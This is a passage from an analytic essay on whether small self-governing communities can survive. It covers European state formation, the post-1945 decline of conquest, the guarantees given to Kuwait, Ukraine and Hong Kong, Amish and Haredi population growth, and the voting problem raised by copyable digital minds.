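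Rough terrain kept Europe from being ruled by a single state, but small communities would still have had to live beside neighbours large enough to absorb them. In the simulation, Europe starts with 1,285 polities and ends about as concentrated as it would be with five equal states. Some small polities survive around the edges of the medium-sized ones, but most do not.

### What the survivors had to become

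Tilly explains which European polities lasted by how their rulers prepared for war. A ruler who wants to fight needs soldiers, food and money, and to get them he has to build an army, a tax system and an administration. These organisations then become the core of the state. Rulers who failed to build them lost land to rulers who did. According to *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State*, a Broadstreet blog post, this is still the dominant theory of how states form.

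Prussia's rulers, for example, rebuilt their administration to support an army after neighbouring states had badly exploited Brandenburg, Prussia's core territory, during the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648. A century later, Prussia defeated Austria. Russia made similar reforms and defeated Sweden in 1709. Austria had to reform too, and the three states later divided Poland among themselves. Copying also strained a state's resources. Koyama estimates that Sweden had 8.5% of its population under arms in 1707, and its military power collapsed later in the century.

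The states that survived kept their languages and, for the most part, their churches. But each had to tax, count and conscript its people much as its rivals did, so a community founded to avoid taxes or armies could not have stayed independent without adopting them. The pattern also appeared outside Europe. Japan, which industrialized under Western pressure, adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army", a phrase that reformers in China's Warring States had used more than two thousand years earlier.

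Wealth could sometimes make up for size. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Abramson, who argues that trade made small states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic rich enough to survive for centuries against larger neighbours. Both needed unusual wealth to do so, and still had to spend heavily on war.

### Leagues, city-states and treaties

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt thinks this account overstates the role of war. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, he rejects the familiar claim that size and fighting power made the territorial state the natural successor to feudalism. As trade grew at the end of the Middle Ages, three kinds of polity competed to profit from it: territorial states such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe.

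By the mid-seventeenth century, leagues and city-states had declined markedly. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states were better at organising trade and keeping agreements. A king could make everybody contribute to a common cost, while each town in a league was tempted to let the others pay. The king could also impose one set of weights and one coinage, which made business cheaper, and sign treaties that bound all his subjects.

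The treaties gave territorial states an advantage that grew as more of them appeared. The Independent Institute notes in its review of Spruyt's book that these states found it easier to deal with partners organised like themselves, so others came under pressure to adopt the same structure or be left out. City-states were often divided internally, but they had recognised borders, and the state system could accommodate them after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The Hansa had neither borders nor a central government. According to *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, it tried to copy its more successful rivals and planned a tighter association, but it broke up. Danzig and some other large towns continued as city-states.

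Spruyt's explanation is hard to separate from a military one, because a state that can make everybody pay for a harbour can also make everybody pay for an army, and the leagues declined while armies were growing. But his explanation accounts for something that a purely military theory cannot. If only fighting power had counted, the smallest city-states should have disappeared first, but some of them outlived the Hansa, which had far more people and money.

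The Hansa is probably the closest thing Europe had to an archipelago without a UniGov. Its towns governed themselves, joined for their own benefit and answered to no common ruler. It lasted about three centuries, but foreign kings could never be sure that all its towns would honour an agreement. Making reliable treaties is less demanding than matching Qin's army. A religious town with a border and a mayor could do it without changing how its people worship or marry, but a commune founded on the principle that nobody has authority to bind anybody else would have to give up that principle.

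## Small states under international guarantees since 1945

The record of small states since 1945 is the best historical evidence that weak communities can survive beside strong ones. In early modern Europe, a small state usually had to be rich or well defended to last, but many states since 1945 have lasted without being either. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 99 in 1960 and 193 by 2011. Some of the newer members have fewer people than a small town and no army.

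### How often states died

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, or about 43 in total. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period, typically because an enemy army took the capital and annexed the land. Nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's earlier book, *State Death*.

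In the nineteenth century the world had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now. One state death every three years therefore gave each state about a 0.5% chance of dying in any year, or 12% in a 25-year generation, compared with 16.7% for the median New Guinea clan. A state was only a little safer than a highland clan, although it had a better chance of coming back. Poland returned after more than a century. About half the states that died violently later revived, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of revival.

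Small states probably died more often than large ones. About 5% of states died in a typical decade, but The Economist estimates that conquest changed the rulers of perhaps 1% of the world's population per decade between 1850 and 1940. Even so, Fazal found that a state's power did not predict its survival well. Lying between two rivals, as Poland and Korea did, mattered more. Diplomatic recognition also mattered. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened embassies there, and Fazal notes that this slight often came before an invasion.

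After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. The world has had about 150 states on average since then, so at the pre-1945 rate about sixty would have died violently by now. The clearest lasting conquest of a whole state is North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975, though many people would call that the end of a civil war.

### Safe borders without self-rule

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, quoted in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, forbids force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". States have respected territorial integrity much more than political independence. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and installed a friendlier government without claiming any Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. The United States overthrew the governments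 of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not change their borders. Fazal counts those two occupations as violent state deaths, so the change after 1945 looks less complete under her definition than it does judging by borders alone.

Hungary kept all its territory in 1956, but it counts here as a case of absorption because it lost its self-government. Cambodia is a harder case, because the government that Vietnam removed had killed well over a million of its own people.

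Safe borders can also protect bad rulers. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that leaders of weak states no longer have to build a working army and administration to keep their neighbours out. For example, Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself. In Nozick's framework, members would leave a community run like this, but most people in Zaire had nowhere to go because no other country had to admit them. A guarantee against conquest therefore has to come with something like Alexander's free ticket out, or it will preserve communities that their members would leave if they could.

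### Why conquest became rare

In 2001, the political scientist Mark Zacher attributed the decline in conquest to a "territorial integrity norm", the shared rule that states should not use force to change borders. By his count, about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 led to territory changing hands, compared with about 30% of those since.

A rule against conquest is not enough by itself. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) and the Kellogg-Briand Pact (1928) both opposed conquest, but within twelve years of the pact Italy had taken Ethiopia, Germany had taken Austria and the Soviet Union had taken the Baltic states. Fazal argues that American power made the rule effective after 1945. The United States came out of the war far stronger than its allies. It had finished its own conquests, wanted no more land, and saw enforcing the rule as a way to keep the world stable. In *State Death*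 (2007), Fazal warned that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

But some regions kept the peace over borders without much American help. Latin American states had settled most of their territorial disputes by the 1930s. African governments agreed in the 1960s to keep their colonial borders, largely because almost all of them had something to lose if anyone began redrawing them. Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, said in 2022 that they did so "not because our borders satisfied us" but for the sake of peace. For an archipelago, this is more encouraging than the American explanation, since it means weak neighbours with similar fears can sometimes restrain one another.

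Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason to avoid fighting each other, including over third countries, but this doesn't explain why Bolivia and Paraguay have not fought again since their war over the Chaco region in the 1930s. Trade is a more general explanation, because a country that can buy its neighbour's oil or grain has less reason to seize the land that produces it, but European countries traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

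All these changes came within a few years of one another, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly. If conquest declined because land no longer makes countries rich, the decline should outlast any particular US administration, but it could reverse quickly if the cause was that the United States punished conquerors.

### Why small states could afford to be small

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries as a trade-off. A large country spreads the cost of its army, courts and embassies over more taxpayers, but its people disagree more about what the government should do.

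In a simple version of their model, people stand evenly along a line of length 1, in order of the policies they prefer. Each country occupies a stretch of length *s*, and its government chooses the policy at the midpoint. If a government has a fixed cost *k*, each citizen pays *k*/*s*. The average citizen stands *s*/4 from the policy chosen. If each unit of distance costs a citizen *a*, the average cost per person is

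*k*/*s* + *as*/4,

which is lowest when *s* = 2√(*k*/*a*). If the fixed cost falls to a quarter of what it was, the best size halves and the world has room for twice as many countries.

Defense is a large part of *k*, the fixed cost of running a country, so a guarantor that protects everybody makes smaller countries affordable. Open trade does too. High tariffs would limit a firm in Luxembourg to its few domestic customers, but with open trade it can sell to all of Europe. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that economic integration should increase the number of countries. The growth in UN membership fits their theory, though most of the new members were former colonies, and empires broke up for many other reasons.

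An archipelago of small communities would also depend on open trade and an outside guarantor, and would control neither. If trade closed or the guarantor left, *k* would rise and many of the communities would suddenly be too small. They couldn't easily merge, because they separated over their disagreements. Alesina and Spolaore also warn that better protection for borders can lead to more local conflicts, because countries break up and then have more borders to quarrel over.

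### Small seizures continued

The political scientist Dan Altman thinks the usual history exaggerates how far conquest declined. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers recognised. His book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, attackers often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and hoped the owner would not fight to get it back, a method called the fait accompli.

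The Economist interprets Altman's data more optimistically. It finds that, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, violent attempts to seize territory have fallen from about one a year to almost none. Both accounts can be right, but the exclusions matter here because Alexander's communities live on small islands. Their best protection would be recognition as states in their own right, because states seldom try to take over the whole of another state.

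The value of the land explains little about these seizures. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that they often begin with military officers who want to advance their careers by being seen to take territory. If so, having land of little value is not enough to keep a community safe.

Fazal (2025) argues in *Conquests Are Back* that small seizures may also do more harm to the rule against conquest than large ones. When Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, other countries protested and imposed sanctions but did little else, and their restraint may have encouraged the much larger invasion of 2022. Azerbaijan met little opposition when it took over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. Fazal also points to President Trump's refusal to rule out using force to acquire foreign territory such as Greenland. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see such threats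 as an attack on the ban on aggressive war.

Governments that break the rule still make excuses, which Fazal takes as a sign that it still has some force. Russia denies that Ukraine is a real state, and Rwanda denies that it is involved in the fighting in eastern Congo. Most borders are also calm. Around 80% of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and new disputes seldom start after that long without one.

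### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, overran it within two days and soon declared it an Iraqi province. Kuwait had no defense treaty with the United States. Its only general protection was the UN Charter, under which every member promises not to conquer any other and the Security Council may authorize force against a member that does.

The Council demanded an Iraqi withdrawal on the day of the invasion and later authorised military action if Iraq stayed past 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted for the authorisation, though it would probably have vetoed such a resolution a few years earlier. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks and then drove them out in about 100 hours of ground fighting. Kuwait's government returned to power less than seven months after the invasion.

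The coalition had its own reasons to act. With Kuwait's oil, Iraq would have controlled about a fifth of the world's known reserves, and its army stood on the Saudi border. A community of two million people with no oil might have waited longer for help. Enforcement was also less dangerous and less expensive than a war between great powers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and fewer than 150 Americans died in battle. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, and other governments, including Kuwait's, reimbursed most of it.

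### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine was attacked with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops.

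Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It could veto any action by the Security Council. Western governments sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions, but unlike in Kuwait, where a coalition had fought Iraq, no state sent an army to defend Ukraine. Fazal notes that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, and thinks that saving Ukraine is probably not worth a third world war. Nuclear weapons discourage great powers from fighting each other, so they also protected Russia when it invaded a smaller state.

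Ukraine did most of its own defending. By late 2026 Russia held about 19% of the country, including Crimea, according to *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, an Arab News report of an analysis by the news agency AFP. Russia had taken hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2024 and 2025, but only about 10.5 a month since May 2026. *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Факти ICTV, reports a net Russian gain of 19.89 square kilometres in November, as calculated by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Ukraine's general staff claims that Russia had 68,104 soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, which may well be too high because it is an army's count of its enemy's losses. At November's pace, Russia would need about 2,000 years to take the rest of Ukraine. That figure gives an idea of how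 strongly conditions at the front favoured the defender, though it is not a forecast.

Ukraine is unusually large for a small state, with tens of millions of people and more land than France. A community of fifty thousand could not have resisted for four years while its supporters decided what aid to send.

Talks about ending the war have mostly concerned what Ukraine should give up for a better security guarantee than the one it received in 1994. Okaz's *خطة ترمب.. تنازلات أوكرانية مؤلمة مقابل ضمانات أمنية لمدة 10 سنوات*, which follows Axios, describes a US draft from November 2025. The United States and its allies would treat a large, deliberate and sustained Russian attack as a threat to the whole transatlantic community, and could respond with force. The guarantee would last ten years and could be renewed. In return, Ukraine would hand over more land in the east, limit its army to 600,000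 troops and write into its constitution that it would never join NATO. It would lose the guarantee if it fired a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg without cause.

In January 2026, 444 reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Washington had made its security guarantees for Ukraine depend on a peace deal that gave up Donbas, the eastern region that Russia wants in full. The White House denied setting conditions. The part of Donbas that Ukraine still holds is an important defensive line that Russia had failed to take in four years of fighting, according to 444's *Az Egyesült Államok csak akkor garantálja Ukrajna biztonságát, ha átadják a Donbaszt* (2026). President Zelensky said in January that the guarantee document was ready to sign, but by March the United States had not signed anything, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The trade-off Ukraine won't make*.

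In November 2026 American negotiators raised the new possibility that Ukraine might leave Donbas in exchange for NATO membership. The Straits Times' *US proposes Ukraine cede territory in exchange for joining NATO* (2026) quotes Zelensky as saying he would put a confirmed package of guarantees to the Ukrainian public. Infostart's *Ha Ukrajna a NATO tagja lesz, akkor kivonul a Donbászból?* (2026) reports that he ruled out recognising the occupied land as Russian. Russia says it will never accept Ukraine in NATO.

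The Americans have also privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine after the war, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). They offer something "like" Article 5, the clause under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but have not specified in writing who would do what. France, Germany and Britain lead a group that might send a force, but only after a ceasefire, and Russia says it would regard foreign troops as a legitimate target. The basic difficulty, as the Kyiv Independent describes it, is that Russia may refuse guarantees strong enough for Ukraine, while those Ukraine's partners will offer may be too weak to deter another invasion.

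Ukraine has reason to be careful about giving up fortified ground for a promise of security. It gave up nuclear warheads for such a promise in 1994, and if a new promise failed, it would have to fight the next war from a worse position.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong had the most detailed promise of the three. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to return the colony to China in 1997, and China agreed that Hong Kong would keep its capitalist economy, its courts and its freedoms of speech, press and assembly for fifty years. Beijing would handle only defense and foreign affairs. The two governments registered the treaty with the United Nations.

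The Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984 is a tempting model for an archipelago of self-governing communities because it provided for two very different systems in one country, with a written boundary between them. However, the promise of autonomy for Hong Kong came from China, which would rule the territory. The treaty named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and China could veto any action by the UN Security Council. In 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the declaration was a historical document that no longer had any practical significance.

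After huge protests in Hong Kong in 2019, China's national legislature imposed a security law in June 2020, bypassing Hong Kong's own legislature. The law set penalties of up to life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and allowed mainland courts to try some cases. In 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and introduced political vetting for candidates. China says the law restored order and the matter is internal, while Britain says China is breaking the treaty. Britain has offered visas to millions of Hong Kong residents. This allowed many to leave but did little to preserve Hong Kong's institutions, just as fleeing did little to preserve defeated clans in New Guinea.

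China could have broken its promise at any time after 1997, but it kept most of it for more than twenty years. One possible reason it stopped is that Hong Kong had become less valuable to it. Hong Kong's economy grew, but the mainland's grew much faster, so Hong Kong's fell from about 18% of the mainland's size in 1997 to between 2% and 3% in 2020. The protests probably had more effect on the timing. Still, a community that relies on its usefulness to a neighbour for protection has to keep up with that neighbour's growth.

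### Who could enforce each promise

| | Who promised what | Who could enforce it | Cost of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | All UN members: not to conquer one another | The United States and its allies | A short war against a state without nuclear weapons | Independence restored in under seven months |
| Ukraine | Russia, the United States and Britain: to respect its borders | Ukraine itself, with foreign weapons; others only at the risk of nuclear war | Years of war, mostly at Ukraine's expense | Independent, with about 19% of its territory under occupation |
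| Hong Kong | China, in a treaty with Britain: fifty years of autonomy | Nobody outside China | A confrontation with China that nobody would risk | Autonomy curtailed after 23 years |

The most general of these guarantees did the most for the people it covered, and the most detailed did the least. Careful drafting could not make up for the lack of anyone both able and willing to enforce the terms. The states that rescued Kuwait had a strong interest in the outcome and faced a weak opponent. Ukraine's supporters also had an interest, but the risk was so great that they left the fighting to the Ukrainians.

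Three famous crises are a poor sample for judging guarantees, because a guarantee that works may prevent a crisis. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and a long border with Russia. The Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. It regained independence in 1991 and joined NATO in 2004. Since then, Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which are not in NATO, but has not invaded Estonia. NATO membership may have deterred Russia, or Russia may have wanted Georgia and Ukraine more.

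## Fast-growing religious communities: the Amish and the Haredim

Even if a community is guaranteed against invasion, neighbours who have more children can still replace it. The Amish and the Haredim are growing quickly enough to make this a practical question.

The Amish are Christians, nearly all in the United States and Canada, who travel by horse and buggy and refuse to fight in wars. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, live under strict religious law and hold that men should ideally spend their lives studying Torah. The Amish figures come from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). The figures for Israel's Haredim come from two recent counts, one in Regev and Miletzky's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the other in Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel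 2025* (2025).

| | Amish | Haredim, per Regev and Miletzky | Haredim, per Cahaner and Malach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 (June 2026) | 1.31 million (2025) | 1.45 million (2025) |
| Children per woman | Five or more | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Young people who stay | 85% or more | 86.5% | No figure |
| Growth per year | About 3.2% since 2017 | 3.45% | 4.2% |

The two Haredi counts differ by about 140,000 people, largely because it is hard to say who is Haredi. Regev and Miletzky use an algorithm to identify Haredim from school, address and other government records, and they count fewer than the usual estimates do.

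The Young Center says the Amish double about every 20 years. At that rate they would number eight billion in a little under 300 years.

### Why strict groups might inherit the earth

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made the best-known case for replacement in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). When almost everyone had large families and many children died, beliefs about family size had little effect on which groups grew. Modern medicine and contraception have made family size largely a choice, so values matter more. Secular people choose to have few children. Moderate believers have a few more, but many of those children become secular. Strict groups run their own schools, marry among themselves and have many children, most of whom stay. Kaufmann expects these groups to grow at the expense of the other two, even without converting anyone.

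The economist Robin Hanson expects low birth rates to shrink the world's dominant culture, and thinks insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim could replace it, much as Christians grew from a small sect to the majority of the Roman Empire in a few centuries. He argues that insularity matters as much as birth rates, because it shields these groups from the outside habits that have reduced family size almost everywhere else.

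The growth of the Amish is an example of competitive selection without war. They don't have large families in order to outnumber anyone, but the customs that produce large families still become more common.

### Six children and 85% retention

If couples in a strict group have six children and 85% of those children stay, each couple adds 5.1 members to the next generation, so the group multiplies by 2.55. If couples in the rest of the population have 1.6 children, the rest multiplies by 0.8. The ratio of the group to everyone else then grows by a factor of 2.55 / 0.8, or about 3.2, per generation.

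A group that starts at 0.1% of the population, roughly the Amish share of the United States, reaches 9% after four generations and 51% after six, which is 150 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

The result is very sensitive to both numbers. In every row of the table the group starts at 0.1% and the majority has 1.6 children per couple.

| Children per couple | Retention | Group multiplies by | Share after six generations | Generations to reach half |
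|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 51% | 6 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.13 | 26% | 7 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.80 | 11% | 9 |
| 4 | 85% | 1.70 | 8% | 9 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.28 | 1.6% | 15 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.2% | 59 |

In the last row the group is dying out, but it still gains share because the majority is dying out faster.

These figures don't account for what happens to people after they leave. If they join the majority and have 1.6 children like everyone else there, the group reaches 45% after six generations instead of 51%. Its share also never exceeds about 80%, because people who leave keep adding to the majority.

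An effective right to leave protects the neighbours of a fast-growing community as well as its members, because it slows the community's growth. In an archipelago, UniGov's classes about other communities and its free tickets out would probably reduce retention. Leaving is much harder for a young Haredi man today. Cahaner and Malach report that only 16% of Haredi boys take any of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of boys in the other Jewish state schools, so someone who leaves at twenty may have to start his education again. If better schooling and a ticket cut retention from 85% to 60%, the group in the example would make up 11% of the population after 150 years instead of half.

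### Whether the birth rates will last

High Haredi fertility is fairly recent. According to Regev and Miletzky, Haredi women averaged 4.8 children in 1955. The figure rose to 7.3 in 2003, as full-time study for men became the norm, and has since fallen to 6.2. They suggest housing costs, cuts in child allowances and women's more demanding jobs as possible reasons for the decline. Fertility also varies widely among Haredim. Women in the Hasidic stream average 7 children and women in the Sephardic stream 5.3, while Haredi women in Tel Aviv average only 3.4.

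Israel's Arab citizens show how far a high birth rate can fall. In the 1970s they had more children per woman than the Haredim, peaking at 6.2, which is the Haredi rate now. By 2022 their rate had fallen to 2.6.

The Hutterites, a Christian group on the North American plains who hold their property in common, live more like the Amish. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found in the 1950s that Hutterite women who had completed their families averaged more than ten children. Hutterite fertility fell steeply over the following decades even though the colonies stayed separate and devout, so those traits do not guarantee that a group will keep having large families.

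Amish growth may be slowing too. The Young Center's figures imply growth of 3.2% a year since 2017 but only 2.5% in the latest year. At that lower rate, the population would double in 28 years rather than 20. One year is weak evidence, especially because the Center estimates the population from almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

Forecasts of Haredi growth depend heavily on birth rates. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projected that the Haredim would make up 32% of Israel's population by 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect 23%, or about 5.1 million people, if Haredi women continue to have an average of 6.2 children, and 18% if the average drops to 5. Even their lowest forecast is well above the current share of 12.9%.

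*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the replacement argument. It responds to Kaufmann, among others, and to *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018), which argues that because children of large families tend to have large families, world population is unlikely to level off.

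In the model that Arenberg and colleagues use, people are either high-fertility or low-fertility. Let *F* be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, so that 1 is replacement, and let *p* be the chance that a daughter keeps her mother's type. If nobody switches the other way, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1.

A group can therefore have more than enough children to replace itself and still decline, because too many of the children leave. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% stay high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% switch to the high-fertility type. The whole population shrinks even though daughters closely resemble their mothers in fertility.

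The Amish are currently far from that threshold. Five children per woman means about 2.5 daughters, of whom about 2.1 stay Amish at 85% retention (0.85 × 2.5). At that retention rate, the average would have to fall to about 2.35 children before the group began to shrink, so the model matters for the Amish only if their birth rate drops a long way.

Arenberg and colleagues argue that such drops are normal. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, completed family size was about 20% smaller for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among the religious and the nonreligious alike. But "religious" there means people who attend services, and most of them send their children to ordinary schools and watch the same television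 as everyone else. The Amish and the Haredim have spent generations avoiding both, so we can infer little about them from the American average.

Arenberg and colleagues ask whether the total population will grow, but a small community would also worry about being outnumbered by its neighbours. In their example, the high-fertility type settles at about three-quarters of the population while the total shrinks by a little over 1% a generation. A community can therefore be outnumbered by a neighbour that is also shrinking, if the neighbour shrinks more slowly.

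Researchers still disagree about the long run. *The fertility asymptote* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, describes work by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa, who fitted a model of how parents pass on their culture to American and world data. They find that groups with high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow again. But Geruso and Spears (2026) observe in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not yet recovered. Hanson also has doubts, and in *How Long Will Population Fall* he finds it suspicious that selection for fertility did not show up during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome.

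Strict groups will probably grow as a share of the population for some decades, because many of their next parents have already been born. More than half of Haredim are under 20. A majority after six generations is less certain, because it would require birth rates to hold steady for 150 years, and the Haredi rate has changed within the last 50 years.

### Growing under someone else's protection

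The Amish refuse to use force, as the Moriori did under Nunuku's Law, but American police and soldiers protect their farms, so they can start new settlements without building defences. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, they are also exempt from any military draft, from schooling up to the age of sixteen and from social security. Under these arrangements, they founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and none of the existing ones dissolved. People start settlements to find cheaper farmland, to live near relatives or to get away from a quarrel in their church, much as Alexander's colonists take a ship to another island.

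The arrangement places almost no burden on their hosts because the Amish are so few. If a share *h* of the people who would otherwise serve are exempt, everyone else has to serve 1 / (1 − *h*) times as much to keep the army the same size. Nobody would notice the difference at 0.1%, but everyone else's burden would roughly double at 51%, the share in the example after six generations. A pacifist majority would have to hire soldiers, start fighting or go undefended. The replacement argument usually relies on projecting the group's growth forward and assuming that the protection which made it possible will continue.

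In Israel, the burden of exempting Haredim from military service is already obvious. The exemption began in 1948 with about 400 religious students. By 2023, 169,366 men were in full-time religious study, including older married men, by Cahaner and Malach's count. Only 2,560 Haredi men entered the army in 2024, and most of those the army counts as Haredi no longer consider themselves Haredi. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports an Israel Democracy Institute estimate that Haredim are 23.5% of those eligible for service and will be 40% by 2050. If no Haredim served, everyone else would have to serve about 31% more than under an equal draft now, and 67% more in 2050.

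The Haredim also depend on the majority for money. A third of Haredi families are poor, and Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. Cahaner and Malach think higher state support probably explains the recent surge in full-time students. A majority that pays for a community's way of life can influence how fast the community grows, and the fall in Haredi births after the government cut child allowances may be an example.

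But a growing minority also gains votes. The two main Haredi parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, rose from 8.2% of the vote in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. Freid (2026), in *Shas and United Torah Judaism fear further losses*, reports that the Haredi parties had hoped the election of 27 October 2026 would let them decide who governed and force through an exemption law. Instead, Shas fell from 11 seats to about seven, even though the Haredi population had grown, and United Torah Judaism also won seven.

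The result still left the Haredi parties with leverage, because neither main bloc had a majority. Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief who leads the centrist Yashar party, had ruled out draft exemptions during the campaign, according to AFP's *Israel's Eisenkot courts ultra-Orthodox parties, again rejects Netanyahu's hand* (2026). His bloc had 48 of the 120 seats. Weiss (2026), in *Ultra-Orthodox rabbis demand draft exemption pledges from all 48 Eisenkot bloc lawmakers*, calculated that the two Haredi parties together would bring him to 62. He could also seek support from Arab parties, but two of his lawmakers refused to back a government that relied on Arab parties and excluded the Haredim.

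By early December, Eisenkot was negotiating to put the exemption he had opposed into a basic law, one of the statutes that serve Israel as a constitution. *Eisenkot delays coalition announcement as UTJ weighs draft exemption proposal* (Weiss, 2026) describes a draft that would exempt full-time students, without quotas or penalties for their schools, and require other Haredi men to enlist. A committee under a former air force commander would decide who counted as a student, and the government would stop arresting draft evaders. However, i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) reports that the deal includes a target for Haredi enlistment. The deal was still unsigned on 4 December. The party's rabbis had yet to approve the text, and lawmakers were accusing Eisenkot's negotiators of capitulating, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot’s conscription deal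 sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions* (2026).

A minority of about 13% may therefore win constitutional protection for its exemption from military service long before it could outvote other Israelis. That would protect its way of life from the courts, but Israel would still need soldiers. *Netanyahu loses religious party's support* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that many other Israelis already resent the exemption because the wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran have forced reservists to serve several tours of duty. If the Haredi share of the population keeps growing, either more Haredim will have to fight or a shrinking share of Israelis will have to serve even more. Large-scale enlistment would change Haredi life considerably, because it would take young men out of the schools that keep them in the community.

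Separate islands would ease some of this. A community that grew quickly would fill its own land, and the others could refuse to admit the people it had no room for. The difficulty would return wherever the islands shared something, such as an army that every community contributed to or a council with votes based on population.

### Minds that can be copied

Human populations grow slowly enough for other people to react. The Amish take at least 20 years to double, and Israelis have argued about the exemption since 1948. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider minds that run on computers and could be copied like software. A copy might take hours or less to make, and it would be an adult from the start. It would begin with the original's values, so retention would start at 100%.

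Suppose a country of ten million voters gives the vote to a thousand such minds, and their number doubles every day. They would be a majority on the fourteenth day. In practice they would run out of computers first, so whoever could buy the most computers would have the most votes.

Giving every mind an equal income fails in a similar way. If the income is more than a copy costs to run, each new copy pays for itself. Copying stays worthwhile until the income per person falls to the cost of running one more mind, which may be far too little to feed a human being. A society that can make people this way has to limit copying or stop giving each person an equal vote and income.

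Giving each community an equal share, whatever its size, would not solve the problem, because a community could split in two and claim twice as much. Fixing the shares when the archipelago is founded would work better, since a community that split would only divide the share it already had. But a growing community would also have to divide its share among more people. If the Amish grew 2.55-fold each generation, after six generations a child would inherit less than a two-hundredth of each founder's claim, while children in a shrinking neighbouring community would each inherit more than their great-grandparents did.

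## Defensive technology as protection for small communities

A small community has less need of a protector if it is hard to attack. Mountains and forests helped protect communities in New Guinea and parts of Europe, but a community without such terrain can't create it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants technology to provide similar protection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up inventions that make protecting things easier than attacking them, especially those that work without a powerful authority in charge. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

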